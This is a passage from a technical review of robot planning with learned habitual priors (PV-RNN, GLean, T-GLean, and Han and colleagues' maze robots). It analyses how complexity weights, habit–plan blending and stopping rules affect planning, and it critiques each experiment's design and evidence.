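For the robots, it matters whether complexity is limited over the whole trial or penalised at each step. Each new search penalises only departures from the habit that the current memory produces, not those the robot has already made. At 0.1 nats per step, a 50-step trial adds up to 5 nats, which is enough to raise the chance of a collision during the trial from 0.1% to 80%.

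## Simulated agents that learn habits from demonstrations

How far a plan departs from habit depends on the complexity weight and the width of the habitual prior. Matsumoto and Tani varied the weight in GLean (goal-directed latent variable inference) by training the same network with a weak, an intermediate and a strong setting. GLean learns its habits from demonstrated movements, without any reward. Its desired observations are positions instead of camera images. The goal is the agent's own final position in the first experiment and the final positions of a gripper and two blocks in the second.

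### A prior for every step

Ahmadi and Tani (2018), in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*, introduced the recurrent network that GLean uses, the PV-RNN. Each layer has a memory $d$ and a few latent variables $z$. At every step the memory changes according to

$$h_t=\Big(1-\frac1\tau\Big)h_{t-1}+\frac1\tau\big(W d_{t-1}+V z_t\big),\qquad d_t=\tanh(h_t)$$

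where $W$ and $V$ are learned weights and $\tau$ controls how slowly the layer changes. (Every layer except the top one also receives the memory of the layer above.) The network then computes the next habitual prior from its memory, using two more sets of learned weights:

$$\mu^p_{t+1}=\tanh(M d_t),\qquad \sigma^p_{t+1}=\exp(S d_t)$$

At the first step there is no memory yet, so the prior is a standard bell curve with a complexity weight of its own.

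Each step of each training path has its own adjustable numbers, $a_t$ and $b_t$, which set the posterior's mean to $\tanh(a_t)$ and its standard deviation to $\exp(b_t)$. Training backpropagates the prediction error into these numbers and the shared weights. The network never receives an observation as input, a design Ahmadi and Tani chose because networks that do often learn to ignore $z$. To plan, GLean starts a new set of these numbers at zero and adjusts only those.

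As in the 2024 maze robot, the prior learns only from the complexity term. If that term has a low weight, the prior stays close to its random starting values during training, so habitual behaviour is erratic. If the weight is high, the prior and posterior have to match closely at every step. Random variation in $z$ adds to the prediction error, so training narrows the posterior, and the high weight makes the prior narrow with it. Both standard deviations end up near zero, and the network becomes almost deterministic. With a fixed prior, as in the 2023 maze robot, a high weight instead pushes the posterior towards the prior's noise.

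The prior can match the posterior even at a fork in the path, if the network chooses the direction at the first step and carries that choice forward in its memory. Without an early choice, the prior at the fork has to cover both directions. Suppose the posterior there has a mean of 0.8 on paths that go left and −0.8 on paths that go right, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best single prior then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.81, and the divergence is 2.1 nats on every path. With a weight of 0.2, this adds 0.42 to the loss. The network can avoid most of that by choosing at the first step, where the weight is only 0.01 or less.

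Ahmadi and Tani showed this with sequences that repeat a 1, a 0 and a random digit, which is 1 with probability 0.7. They gave trained networks the first latent value of a 24-digit training sequence and had them generate the rest. With a weight of 0.1, the first mistake came on average at digit 22, so the network had memorised even the random digits. With a weight of 0.0001, it came at digit 8. They also let the networks generate digits freely and compared 12-digit strings from the output with the training data. The divergence was 0.07 nats for a weight of 0.025, but 5.0 for 0.1 and 5.6 for 0.0001. The network with a weight of 0.025 had learned which digits were random, as its prior was wide for those digits and narrow for the others. The network with a weight of 0.1 had almost no randomness left and imitated the random digits through deterministic chaos.

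### Drawn paths to two goal areas

GLean's first task takes place in a square with sides of length 1. The demonstrations are paths drawn with a computer mouse. They run from one corner to a fork near the middle, then around obstacles to a goal area at the top left or the bottom right, with half the paths ending in each area. Each path has 30 steps and reaches the fork at about step 10. The network has two layers with three latent variables in total.

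Matsumoto and Tani first ran each network 60 times, letting it act from habit. The weak, intermediate and strong networks went left on 38%, 47% and 55% of runs, but with so few runs none of these shares differs reliably from one half. The networks differed more clearly in the shapes of their paths. The weak network's paths were noisy and strayed far from the drawn ones, while the strong network failed to learn how widely the goals were spread, especially on the right.

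They then gave each network the first latent value from a training path that ended on the left. The strong network went left on all 60 runs, the intermediate one on 70% and the weak one on 57%. So the strong network's direction was set at the start, as the argument about the fork predicts. In the intermediate network, the divergence between posterior and prior peaked at step 8 or 9, just before the fork. Some of the weak network's paths switched sides after the fork.

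For the planning test, each network received the start and end points of 20 new paths, with goals in the same two areas. Matsumoto and Tani repeated the planning 10 times and compared each plan with the path the person had drawn to that goal. Path error is the root-mean-square distance between the plan and the drawn path. The table shows the bottom layer's weights, and the top layer's are half as large.

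| Complexity weight | Divergence from the prior (nats) | Path error | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.00001) | 159.1 | 0.0615 | 0.0000052 |
| Intermediate (0.01) | 3.36 | 0.0344 | 0.000078 |
| Strong (0.2) | 0.17 | 0.0375 | 0.00067 |

The weak network ends closest to the goal but takes the worst path. GLean's objective measures error only at the first and last steps, so only the complexity term constrains the steps in between. With the weak weight, a departure of 159 nats from the prior adds less than 0.002 to the objective, whereas 3.36 nats adds about 0.03 with the intermediate weight. The search can therefore use almost any values of $z$ that bring the last step onto the goal. Staying closer to the weak network's prior would not have produced a smooth path either, because training barely changed that prior.

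The other rows are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, Matsumoto and Tani describe the last column as a distance, but they also report that the strong network's plans visibly miss their goals, and a gap of 0.00067 would be invisible on a plot of the square. The numbers may be squared distances, which would make the misses about 0.002, 0.009 and 0.026. Second, the path errors of the intermediate and strong networks are close. They differ by more than the variation between planning runs, but Matsumoto and Tani trained only one network per setting, so training from another random start might have reversed their order.

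### Goals between the two areas

GLean failed when the goal lay outside the areas used in training. Matsumoto and Tani gave the intermediate network 10 goals between the two areas, which an agent could reach by going straight on at the fork. The plans instead turned left towards the left goal area. Matsumoto and Tani attribute this to the prior, which strongly favours turning left or right.

That explanation is plausible, but a large enough goal error should outweigh the complexity penalty, and there are other possible causes. The network may have no value of $z$ that produces a straight path, because its training data contained none. The tanh function also keeps the mean of every $z$ between −1 and 1, whatever the complexity weight. Or the search may have started towards the left area and got stuck, because any small change to a left-turning path could have made the plan worse. Planning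 again with the same network and a complexity weight of zero would have helped to separate these explanations, since the penalty could not be the cause if the plans still turned left.

### Grasping and placing blocks

The second experiment used a simulation of the Torobo Arm, a robot arm with eight joints and a gripper. Two 5 cm blocks and two circles of the same width lay in front of the arm, in positions that varied by about 3 cm from trial to trial. The arm had to pick up one block and put it on one of the circles. The network learned from 120 demonstrations, each 80 steps long. At test time, it received the starting joint angles and the starting and final positions of the gripper and blocks, and had to work out the movement in between. A trial succeeded if the released block overlapped its target circle.

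Matsumoto and Tani compared GLean with two other models built on the same kind of recurrent network. The stochastic-initial-state model has latent variables only at the first step, so a single early choice determines the whole movement. The forward model has no latent variables. It predicts the next sensor readings from joint angles, and its search adjusts the angles directly to reach the goal. The success rates come from 20 new layouts with 10 plans each. Path error and planned distance from the goal are on a scale from 0 to 1, and placement error covers only successful trials.

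| Model | Path error | Planned distance from the goal | Success | Placement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLean, weak weight | 0.0387 | 0.000057 | 51.5% | 1.74 cm |
| GLean, intermediate weight | 0.0230 | 0.000069 | 86.0% | 1.52 cm |
| GLean, strong weight | 0.0242 | 0.00013 | 60.5% | 2.02 cm |
| Stochastic initial state | 0.0257 | 0.000078 | 68.0% | 2.02 cm |
| Forward model | 0.1504 | 0.0068 | 0% | none |

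The strong network's path error was only 5% higher than the intermediate network's, but its success rate was 25.5 percentage points lower. The gripper has to be in the right place when it closes on the block, halfway through the movement, and an error at that moment can have little effect on an average over 80 steps. This also explains why the weak network placed blocks less accurately than the intermediate one, even though its planned movements ended closest to the goal. A block picked up off-centre will probably also be off-centre when the gripper puts it down.

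The best weight is hard to find. In the bottom layer, the three settings were 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.002, and halving the best one, 0.0008, lowered the success rate by 34.5 percentage points. Matsumoto and Tani found good values by trial and error and list this as a significant drawback, though their preliminary tests suggested that the choice matters less with plenty of training data. This tuning also makes the comparison with other models somewhat favourable to GLean, because they chose the best of three GLean networks by its results on the test layouts and report no similar choice for the other two models.

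### Why the forward model failed

Matsumoto and Tani checked whether the forward model planned badly because it predicted badly. Given the true movements up to the present, its average error one step ahead was 0.0119, compared with 0.0107 for the stochastic-initial-state model and 0.0086 for GLean. They concluded that its predictions were good enough and that it failed because, as with Tani's 1996 planner, nothing restricted its search to familiar movements.

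*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) supports this mechanism. It describes how an unrestricted search proposes action sequences unlike those in the training data, for which the world model's predictions become badly wrong. The one-step test could not reveal such errors because it used movements from proper demonstrations.

The forward model's results only partly fit the explanation that its search exploited errors in the model. If it had, the model should have predicted that the plans would end very close to the goal, but their predicted distance from it was about 100 times that of GLean's plans. The search therefore failed to reach the goal even in the model's predictions, perhaps because adjusting joint angles through 80 steps of a recurrent network is difficult. The number of variables doesn't explain the difference, since the forward model's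 search sets 640 joint angles, while GLean's sets 960 numbers (a mean and a standard deviation for each of six latent variables at every step).

The comparison was also unfair to forward models in general, because the one tested did not include a reason to favour any movement over another. *Incremental Learning of Goal-Directed Actions in a Dynamic Environment by a Robot* (2023), a later paper from the same line of work, describes forward-model planning as using an added constraint, such as keeping motor torque low. A designer can also combine a forward model with a learned habit. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a second network on the same trajectories as the forward model and used it to keep plans close to familiar ones. This improved planning whether or not the search used gradients. *Model-Based Offline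 Planning* (2020) combines a forward model with a network that imitates the recorded actions and guides the search towards them.

Either method would have been a better baseline. The 100% failure rate of a planner without any prior is good evidence that a planner with few demonstrations needs one, but it doesn't show that the prior has to be over latent variables. The stochastic-initial-state model is a more informative comparison because it also learns its movements from the demonstrations and plans by searching over $z$. GLean's 18-point lead over that model suggests that choices later in the movement are useful, though GLean had the benefit of a tuned weight.

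### Training weight and planning weight

Matsumoto and Tani used the same complexity weight for training and planning. The weight determines how precise the prior becomes during training and how heavily the agent penalises departures from that prior during planning. A strong weight in both phases therefore strengthens habit in two ways.

In the earlier example with a goal at position 4, the plan reached 1.14 with a planning weight of 10 alone, 0.55 with a prior variance of 0.04 alone, and only 0.06 with both. GLean's results combine the two effects, so they can't show how an agent would behave if only its planning weight changed. Matsumoto and Tani left that experiment to future work, and suggested that a shift in the weight during planning might resemble the way expert athletes choke under pressure.

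Ohata and Tani (2020), in *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition*, changed the weight only after training, in a task without planning. Their network imitated recorded human movements, which it received as joint angles and video, and it continually revised $z$ to fit the last 30 steps. They trained 10 copies from different random starts, then tested each with the training weights multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Larger weights held the posterior closer to the prior, so the network followed its own expectations more and the human's movements less closely than it did with smaller weights.

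In this test, smaller weights also gave better predictions of the next step, whereas GLean did best with an intermediate weight. This suggests that GLean's optimum may come largely from training, where too small a weight leaves the prior unlearned and too large a weight leads to memorisation. But a small weight does less harm in imitation than in planning, because the imitating network has an observation to fit at every step, while GLean has none between the start and the goal. A very small planning weight might therefore produce erratic paths even with a well-trained prior.

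Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, made the same separation in a humanoid robot that a person tried to push from one movement pattern into another. The person needed more force when the weight after training was larger, and also for transitions the robot had never practised.

### Dependence on good demonstrations

In each of GLean's 120 demonstrations, the arm picked up a block and delivered it to a circle, so GLean only had to select a suitable movement and adjust it to a new layout. This does require generalisation, but it doesn't test whether a planner can produce good behaviour from habits that often fail.

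In 2025, Matsumoto and colleagues ran such a test in a simulated T-maze, where an agent looks for a red floor at the end of one of the upper arms. The colour of the floor at the bottom of the maze shows which arm has the red floor. Of the 80 demonstrations, half visited this cue first and half ended at the red floor, but the demonstrator did not use the cue to choose an arm. The researchers compared three agents over 100 trials each.

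| Agent | Visited the cue | Found the red floor |
|---|---|---|
| Habit only | 55% | 70% |
| T-GLean, without information gain | 0% | 60% |
| EFE-GLean, with information gain | 96% | 94% |

When T-GLean was given a goal, it abandoned the useful habit of visiting the cue. Matsumoto and colleagues explain that it has no incentive to seek information and relies on a human tutor to demonstrate the right behaviour. As the derivations predict, its search can also settle on a plan that relies on luck, in which the agent goes straight to one arm and the floor there happens to be red. Visiting the cue first would not bring the predicted final observation any closer to red. The difference in success between T-GLean and the habitual agent is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in how often they visit the cue is not.

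GLean also planned offline, working out all 80 steps before the arm moved, so the arm could not correct its plan if the gripper arrived slightly to one side of a block. The success rates therefore measure the accuracy of a fixed plan, and updating the plan from new observations might have prevented some failures. Matsumoto and colleagues added this ability in T-GLean and used it on a physical robot.

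Replanning helps only if the agent keeps track of what it has already observed. In a harder version of the T-maze, with an obstacle in the upper corridor, EFE-GLean found the red floor on 97% of trials when it fitted $z$ to the last 60 steps. With only 30 steps, its success rate fell to 74%. It still visited the cue on 96% of trials, but it sometimes seemed to forget the colour on the way back and went to the wrong arm.

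## Simulated agents that learn habits from reward

GLean can form habits only after someone has demonstrated the task. Han, Doya, Li and Tani's maze robots instead start with random movements and learn their habits from reward.

The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic. Its critic is a set of value networks that learn to estimate how much reward will follow a movement, with later rewards counting for less. Its actor is the policy network, which learns to make movements with high estimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for varied movements, which keeps the robot from settling on one routine too early. The robot stores its images, movements and rewards in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

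Reward and the critic's estimates affect the robot's plan only through training, because neither appears in the free energy that the robot minimises when it plans. During training, the actor's errors flow back into the networks that compute $z$, so $z$ comes to encode whatever helps to earn reward as well as whatever helps to predict images.

Han and colleagues compared habitual routes with planned ones in the 2021 arena. Given a picture of a corner, the robot drove straight there and still avoided the obstacles. Han and colleagues call this planning near-optimal, but they show the routes of only one example robot and give no success rate. The planned routes were shorter, which is unsurprising because the picture identified which of the two corners to visit and the habitual robot lacked this information.

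### Learning to use both exits

The T-maze experiment of 2023 provides better evidence. The maze's two exits are equally good, so a robot that always leaves by the left one loses no reward. But that robot has no habit of going right, which it would need if someone later gave it a picture of the right-hand exit. Han and colleagues therefore wanted robots whose habits were both efficient and diverse.

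They trained 32 robots from different random starts and tested each on 60 trials without a goal. Efficiency was one divided by the average number of steps to an exit. Diversity was the number of trials ending at the less-used exit divided by the number ending at the other. A robot that went left 40 times and right 20 would score 0.5, and one that always went left would score 0. Even a robot that chose by tossing a fair coin would average only about 0.82, because 60 tosses rarely split evenly.

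In one example robot, the values of $z$ at each step overlapped between trials that ended left and trials that ended right, so no single step determined the direction. The network's memory added up the small differences, and after several steps its states for the two directions were clearly different.

Han and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. One version had a deterministic $z$, with no prior and no complexity term. A second version did not predict images. In a third, $z$ neither predicted the next image nor depended on it. They conclude that all three parts help robots form diverse and efficient habits.

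They ran these tests with and without random noise in the movements. For the version with a deterministic $z$, only the runs with noise are informative. Every trial starts from the same place, so without movement noise this robot repeats the same route, and its diversity is zero whatever it has learned.

They also trained robots with complexity weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A weight of 100 gave the best combination of efficiency and diversity. Very large weights gave very low diversity, probably because they force the posterior to match this robot's fixed prior, so that $z$ carries no information about where the robot is going and the networks learn not to use it.

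### Goals that were not part of training

After training, Han and colleagues gave each robot its first goals, which were of five kinds, with six trials for each kind.

| Goal | What counted as success | Success rate | Failures in 192 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a picture | reaching the place in the picture | 97.9% | 4 |
| See more of a colour | leaving by the left exit | 97.4% | 5 |
| See more of a colour | leaving by the right exit | 100% | 0 |
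| Avoid a colour | leaving by the left exit | 99.5% | 1 |
| Avoid a colour | leaving by the right exit | 100% | 0 |

A robot that chose its exit at random would succeed half the time. The robots did better than that, so the colour goals clearly controlled their behaviour. The small differences between the rows mean little, because six trials by the same robot are not independent. One robot with a poor world model could account for all five failures in the second row.

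The various colour goals, such as "see more red", are a limited test of flexibility. In this maze, each one amounts to a choice between left and right, and the robots already had a habit for each. The robots showed that they could work out which of two familiar routes fits a goal described by colour instead of by a picture of a place, but they did not have to find a new route.

In 2024, Han and colleagues ran a similar test with 12 robots and 10 trials per goal, and again reported high success rates. They added a baseline in which the robot received the goal but acted purely from habit. However, the pictures of the exits were no longer new goals, because these robots had pursued such pictures throughout training. Only the colour goals and the pictures of places along the way were new, so the 2023 results are better evidence that planning works for goals outside training.

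### Blending a habit with a plan

The 2023 robot acts either from habit or from a plan, and a programmer decides which. The 2024 robot normally averages the habitual and goal-directed $z$, with weights equal to the inverse of their variances:

$$z_s=\frac{w_p z_p+w_q z_q}{w_p+w_q},\qquad w_p=\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2},\quad w_q=\frac{1}{\sigma_q^2}$$

Here $p$ stands for the habitual prior, $q$ for the goal-conditioned posterior and $s$ for the "synergized" result. Han and colleagues call the habit's share of the total weight the habitual ratio. The precisions, or inverse variances, add up:

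$$\frac{1}{\sigma_s^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_q^2}$$

Suppose $z=-1$ leads to the left exit and $z=1$ to the right. The habit favours left, while the plan favours right with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows what happens as practice makes the habit more precise.

| Standard deviation of the habit | Habitual ratio | Mean of the blend | Standard deviation of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
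| 0.5 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.186 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 80% | −0.60 | 0.089 |
| 0.05 | 94% | −0.88 | 0.049 |

The plan is the same in every row, but the robot's choice moves from right to left.

In 2023, Han and colleagues argued for averaging $z$ instead of movements, because averaging a left turn and a right turn drives the robot into the wall between them. Averaging $z$ doesn't necessarily avoid this, because an average of 0, as in the second row, may lie between the values that the policy network was trained on.

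The blend also becomes more precise when habit and plan disagree, since its standard deviation does not depend on the distance between their means. Han and colleagues reply that minimising the KL divergence widens both distributions when the means are far apart. This is true of the prior during training. For a given posterior, the prior variance with the lowest divergence is

$$\sigma_p^2=\sigma_q^2+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2$$

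With means of −1 and 1 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, the best prior has a standard deviation of about 2, but the prior reaches this width only after many training updates. The prior is fixed while the robot chooses a movement, and the part of the divergence that depends on the means does not depend on the posterior's standard deviation. The posterior can therefore be very narrow around a compromise that neither habit nor plan supports.

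Another problem is that weighting by inverse variance is the best way to combine independent estimates, but the plan and the habit are not independent. The complexity term has already drawn the plan towards the habit, so the blend counts the habit twice. In the earlier example with a goal at position 4, a complexity weight of 0.1 and a prior variance of 0.04 give a plan that reaches 2.46, and blending it with the habit lowers this to 1.78. Han and colleagues also describe the blend as an application of Bayes' rule, citing *Balancing control* (2021), a Bayesian model of how the brain balances goals against habits tied to particular contexts. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence only once, and the search has already done so.

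### When the search stops

The search ends when the average standard deviation of the blend reaches 0.05. This corresponds to a precision of 400, so the precisions of the habit and the plan must add up to 400. If the habit has a standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes 100, and the search has to narrow the plan to a standard deviation of 0.058. If the habit's standard deviation is 0.06, the plan's can be as large as 0.09. If the habit's is 0.05, the habit meets the requirement alone, and the search ends after its first round.

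The rule is meant to explain why people stop planning a route they have driven many times. It saves computation when habit and goal agree. However, it measures only how precise the blend is, not how well the plan matches the goal. A robot with a very precise habit of going left therefore also stops searching after one round when its goal is the exit on the right, which is when it most needs to search.

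Han and colleagues set the threshold of 0.05 by hand, but they report similar results with other thresholds. Their main findings still depend on the assumption that an agent stops thinking once it is precise enough. They built this assumption into the experiment, so the experiment cannot test it.

### From goal to habit

To study how habits take over, Han and colleagues set a reward of 1,000 for the left exit and 500 for the right, with a penalty of 1 for hitting a wall. The robot first moved at random for 100,000 steps without learning, then learned while acting on the blend. Its goal on every trial was a picture taken from its own memories of the place with the highest reward, which at this stage was the left exit. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 random starts.

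The robots quickly learned to go left. As training went on, the standard deviation of the habit fell faster than that of the plan, so the habitual ratio rose. The search also needed fewer rounds to meet the threshold. In this sense, the robots moved from slow planning to fast habit without an explicit instruction to switch.

Training narrowed the habit by making the robot's movements more regular. The same memory was then followed by similar values of $z$, which the prior could fit closely. Part of this regularity came from the training schedule, in which Han and colleagues steadily lowered the randomness that the learning algorithm aimed for in the robot's movements. Some narrowing would therefore probably have occurred even if practice had no other effect.

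The model assumes that a narrow habit becomes dominant. In *Simplicity versus adaptability*, a statement from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, Han explains this shift by saying that the brain prefers behaviour with higher certainty. The simulated robot has this preference because it is built into the weighting formula. The experiment shows that such a preference is enough to produce the shift, but not that brains have it.

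A low habitual ratio early in training also doesn't mean that the robot was planning well. Its world model started learning at the same time as its habits, so its first plans relied on poor predictions and could be precise but still wrong. Testing habit alone and planning alone at each stage would have shown when each could find the exit.

It is also unclear why a habit should ever outweigh a plan. In the example with a goal at position 4, the plan's precision is the habit's precision plus whatever the goal adds, so the habitual ratio is always below one half. If the habit does take most of the weight in the robot, the plan must be less precise than this calculation implies. The world model may be too irregular for the calculation to apply, or the search may stop before it has made the plan precise. In the second case, the stopping rule would help habits to dominate.

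In 2023, Han and colleagues turned a goal into a habit in another way, by training a small network to output the inferred $z$. The network learned to copy the plans from 10 planned trials to the right exit, and an example robot that had used both exits then always went right. In the 2024 robot, reward and planning shape the habit together, and both favour the same behaviour because the goal is always the best-rewarded place.

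### Relearning after long training

Once the robots had learned to go left, Han and colleagues set the reward at the left exit to zero and let learning continue. The right exit, still worth 500, was now the better choice. They also updated the rewards in each robot's memory, so from the next trial its goal was a picture of the right exit.

They compared robots that had trained on the left exit for 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps, with 50 random starts in each group. The longer a robot had trained, the more steps it needed to reach 80% of the best possible performance.

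The measurements only partly fit the seemingly obvious explanation of a stubborn habit. During relearning, the habits of the longest-trained robots became the least precise, and their habitual ratio fell the lowest. These robots relied more on planning than the others did, but their planning was poor too. Their free energy was higher during the first 100,000 steps of relearning, which indicates worse predictions, a larger gap between habit and posterior, or both. Han and colleagues suggest that the complexity term may be responsible, because it ties the habit and the posterior together during training.

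A simpler explanation is the size of the replay buffer, which holds 8,192 sequences of up to 60 steps and replaces the oldest with new ones. If the robot stores each trial as one sequence, 320,000 steps of training fill the buffer when trials average fewer than 39 steps, and a trained robot's trials are probably much shorter than that. The longest-trained robots would then have lost all their records of random exploration, and would have had few recent images of the right arm to keep their world model accurate. After 80,000 steps, many of those records would remain unless trials averaged fewer than about 10 steps. Slow relearning might therefore be due more to forgetting than to habit. Keeping a fixed share of exploration trials in the buffer would have separated these explanations.

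### The first two trials

Behaviour during relearning reflects both old habits and new experience, so psychologists test an animal soon after an outcome has lost its value. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the usual method with rats, which is to pair the food with an injection that makes them ill and then see whether they still run to it.

Han and colleagues imitated this by looking at only the first two trials after the change, in robots that had trained on the left exit for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps. The robots update their networks once every five steps and a trial lasts at most 60 steps, so two trials allow no more than 24 updates, compared with about 16,000 during 80,000 steps of training. Their behaviour in these two trials therefore depended almost entirely on earlier learning.

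Robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps mostly switched to the right exit, while those trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps changed much less. Some robots headed left at first and then turned round. The longer-trained robots had more precise habits and a higher habitual ratio. The statistical tests somewhat overstate the certainty because they treat the 100 trials in each group as independent, although they come from 50 robots with two trials each.

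This is consistent with the relearning results, where long training led to the least precise habits, because the two measurements come from different times. Just after the change, the habit is still as narrow as practice made it. Training on trials that end at the other exit then widens it, as the formula for the best prior variance predicts.

A narrow habit can hold the robot back by getting more weight in the blend, by ending the search sooner, and by raising the complexity penalty on the goal-directed $z$. Moving the mean of one dimension of $z$ by 2 adds 8 nats of complexity if the habit's standard deviation is 0.5, and 800 nats if it is 0.05. With the complexity weight of 0.1, these become penalties of 0.8 and 80. Raising 58 colour values in the predicted image from 0.2 to 0.8, where the goal picture has a 1, would offset the penalty of 80. An image has 3,072 values, and the views at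 the two exits probably differ in many more than 58 of them, so the penalty alone would not usually keep the plan on the left. The blend and the stopping rule probably matter more. Running the same robots with a full search, and then with the plan alone, would show how much each contributes.

The simulation also leaves out how a rat connects the illness with the food and works out that the food is no longer worth running for. Han and colleagues replaced the robot's goal picture themselves, so the robot always had the right goal, and the experiment tests only whether that goal could overcome the habit.

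The maze looked the same after the change, which probably made the habit harder to break. *Balancing control* cites evidence that people break habits more easily when the context changes. The 2024 robot's habits depend on what it sees, so repainting the walls might weaken them, but it would also make the world model's predictions less reliable.

### Planning without the complexity term

Han and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that the complexity term is crucial for planning towards new goals. A robot has too many possible movements to consider them all, and the term keeps the search close to those that have earned reward. Tani likewise says in OIST's statement that habit limits goal-directed behaviour to narrow down the options.

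The direct test would be to let a trained robot plan with a complexity weight of zero while keeping its networks fixed. Neither the 2023 paper nor the main text of the 2024 paper reports this test. The 2023 paper compared weights from 1 to 10,000 but measured only habits. The version with a deterministic $z$ had no complexity term, but Han and colleagues also tested it only on habits, and it had learned different habits from the start.

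Without the term, the robot might plan just as well as before if the search happened to stay among typical values of $z$, because the policy network would still turn them into good movements. But nothing would keep the search there. A value of 5 in one dimension of $z$ almost never occurs under the 2023 robot's prior, so neither the policy network nor the world model has learned to handle it. With the weight of 100 used in 2023, choosing that value adds 1,250 to the free energy, about as much as improving 900 colour values from 0.2 to 0.8 would remove. Without this penalty, the search could choose it for a slight improvement in the predicted picture, even if the prediction was nonsense.

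Han and colleagues also left out the blend in the 2024 tests with new goals, and had the robots act on the goal-directed $z$ alone. The success rates therefore come from pure planning, while the devaluation results come from robots that mixed planning with habit. No experiment in the paper tests whether a robot with a strong habit can pursue a new kind of goal while acting on the blend, which is how the robot is supposed to behave in ordinary use.

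All the numerical results of 2023 and 2024 come from one small maze with two exits. Han and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say they have not yet tried more complex motor tasks. A harder test would add a side room with no reward to the same maze. A trained robot would have little habit of entering the room, but might have seen it during random exploration. Its world model could then recognise a picture of the room, and the test would show whether the planner can find a way in when habit doesn't lead there.

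## Tests on robots and standard benchmarks

A physical robot has to plan while it moves, using imprecise sensors, whereas the simulation of the maze robots pauses while they plan. T-GLean, unlike GLean, can plan this way. In 2022, Matsumoto and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a humanoid robot.

### Goals that end and goals that continue

The simulated agent starts at the bottom of a square with an obstacle in the middle. It senses only the direction and distance of a fixed point. Its goal is a short code that stands for reaching a given place near the top of the square, circling the obstacle clockwise, or circling it anticlockwise. T-GLean predicts this code at every step because circling has no end point.

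After 25 demonstrations of reaching and 2 of circling, the agent reached new places with an average error of about 2% of the square's width, and followed the circular paths with similar accuracy. In a separate test with reaching only, Matsumoto and colleagues reduced the number of demonstrations from 25 to 13, 7 and 4, and found that 7 were enough for stable accuracy.

The humanoid robot, Torobo, had a red cylinder in front of it. It learned from 120 demonstrations of placing the cylinder on a platform and 80 of swinging it up and down, and then had to do either on request from new starting positions. The placing error was 10% of the range of the data, or about 4 cm if the demonstrations used the full width of the platform. The swinging error was 1.5%. Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the difference to poor tracking of the cylinder at the far edge of the workspace. But they also measured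 swinging more leniently, by comparing each swing with the closest demonstration, whereas they compared each placement with the requested position.

The experiment, which had ten placements, three swings and no rival method, shows that a search over $z$ is fast enough to control a real robot, but not that it works better than other methods. Matsumoto and colleagues left it to later work to test whether Torobo could recover after dropping the cylinder, although recovering from mistakes is a main reason for revising a plan.

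### Recognising someone else's goal

The same network can infer a goal from a movement. For this, the search receives observed positions instead of a goal code and looks for values of $z$ that explain them. The network then outputs the goal code for those values.

The habitual prior influences this guess. In the simulation, 25 of the 27 training paths were reaching movements, so the network's first guess for any new path was reaching. A circling path looks much like a reaching path for its first 22 steps. When the two diverged, free energy rose, then fell again once the network changed its guess to circling. The network also adapted when the observed goal changed partway through, but its predictions of the future path became unstable.

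Torobo watched a person move the cylinder by hand, five times for each type of goal. It recognised swinging all five times and placing three times. Random guessing between the two types would get at least eight of ten right in about one in 18 sets of ten trials, so the result suggests that Torobo can tell the goals apart, but the evidence is weak. Recognition also required the person to closely match the timing and positions of the robot's own movements, which people find hard.

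### Camera images on a real arm

To save time, Torobo's planner used two head angles instead of the camera image. *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025) describes a later network of the same family that works without hand-designed simplification of its sensor data. However, while the robot acts, this network only fits $z$ to recent observations, and its objective has no term for a desired observation.

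The robot in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* receives its goals as sentences. It learned from images and joint angles recorded with a real arm, but the researchers never ran its plans on the arm. They compared the predicted images and joint angles with recorded ones, and even a plan that moved the wrong block could have a small average error.

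In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) ran plans for reaching goal images on a real robot arm. The arm faces a dish, a pan, a pot with a lid, and one or two coloured balls. The goal image shows the finished arrangement, for example with the blue ball in the pan. The robot learned from five demonstrations of every valid pair of movements, which came to at least 540 demonstrations and about three hours of recordings.

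One network compresses each 50-step movement into one of 64 codes. Another predicts from a code how the scene will look after the movement, without simulating the steps in between. The planner scores each code by its expected free energy, which is the squared difference between the predicted image and the goal image, minus the expected information gain. The robot then carries out the movement with the lowest score from start to finish, which takes about 10 seconds.

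This planner has no learned habitual prior over the codes, so it doesn't penalise unusual choices. But it can choose only among the 64 movements it learned from demonstrations, which is a stricter limit than such a prior would impose.

The robot succeeded on 70.7% of 164 trials. A diffusion policy that learned to generate movements directly from the current and desired images succeeded on 24.4%. Scoring all 64 movements took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when the planner simulated each movement step by step. The step-by-step version succeeded on only 37.2% of trials. This is surprising because the faster network learned from the same simulations, though it may have averaged out some of their random errors.

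Fujii and Murata's planner had a much smaller lead over the diffusion policy on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with a sliding door, a drawer and two lights. Its overall success rate was 37.5%, compared with 34.8% for the diffusion policy. The planner was much better with the door and the drawer, but it never switched the light bulb on or off, while the diffusion policy succeeded 52.6% of the time. The planner may have failed with the bulb because a light changes few pixels, so a squared difference between images gives it little weight.

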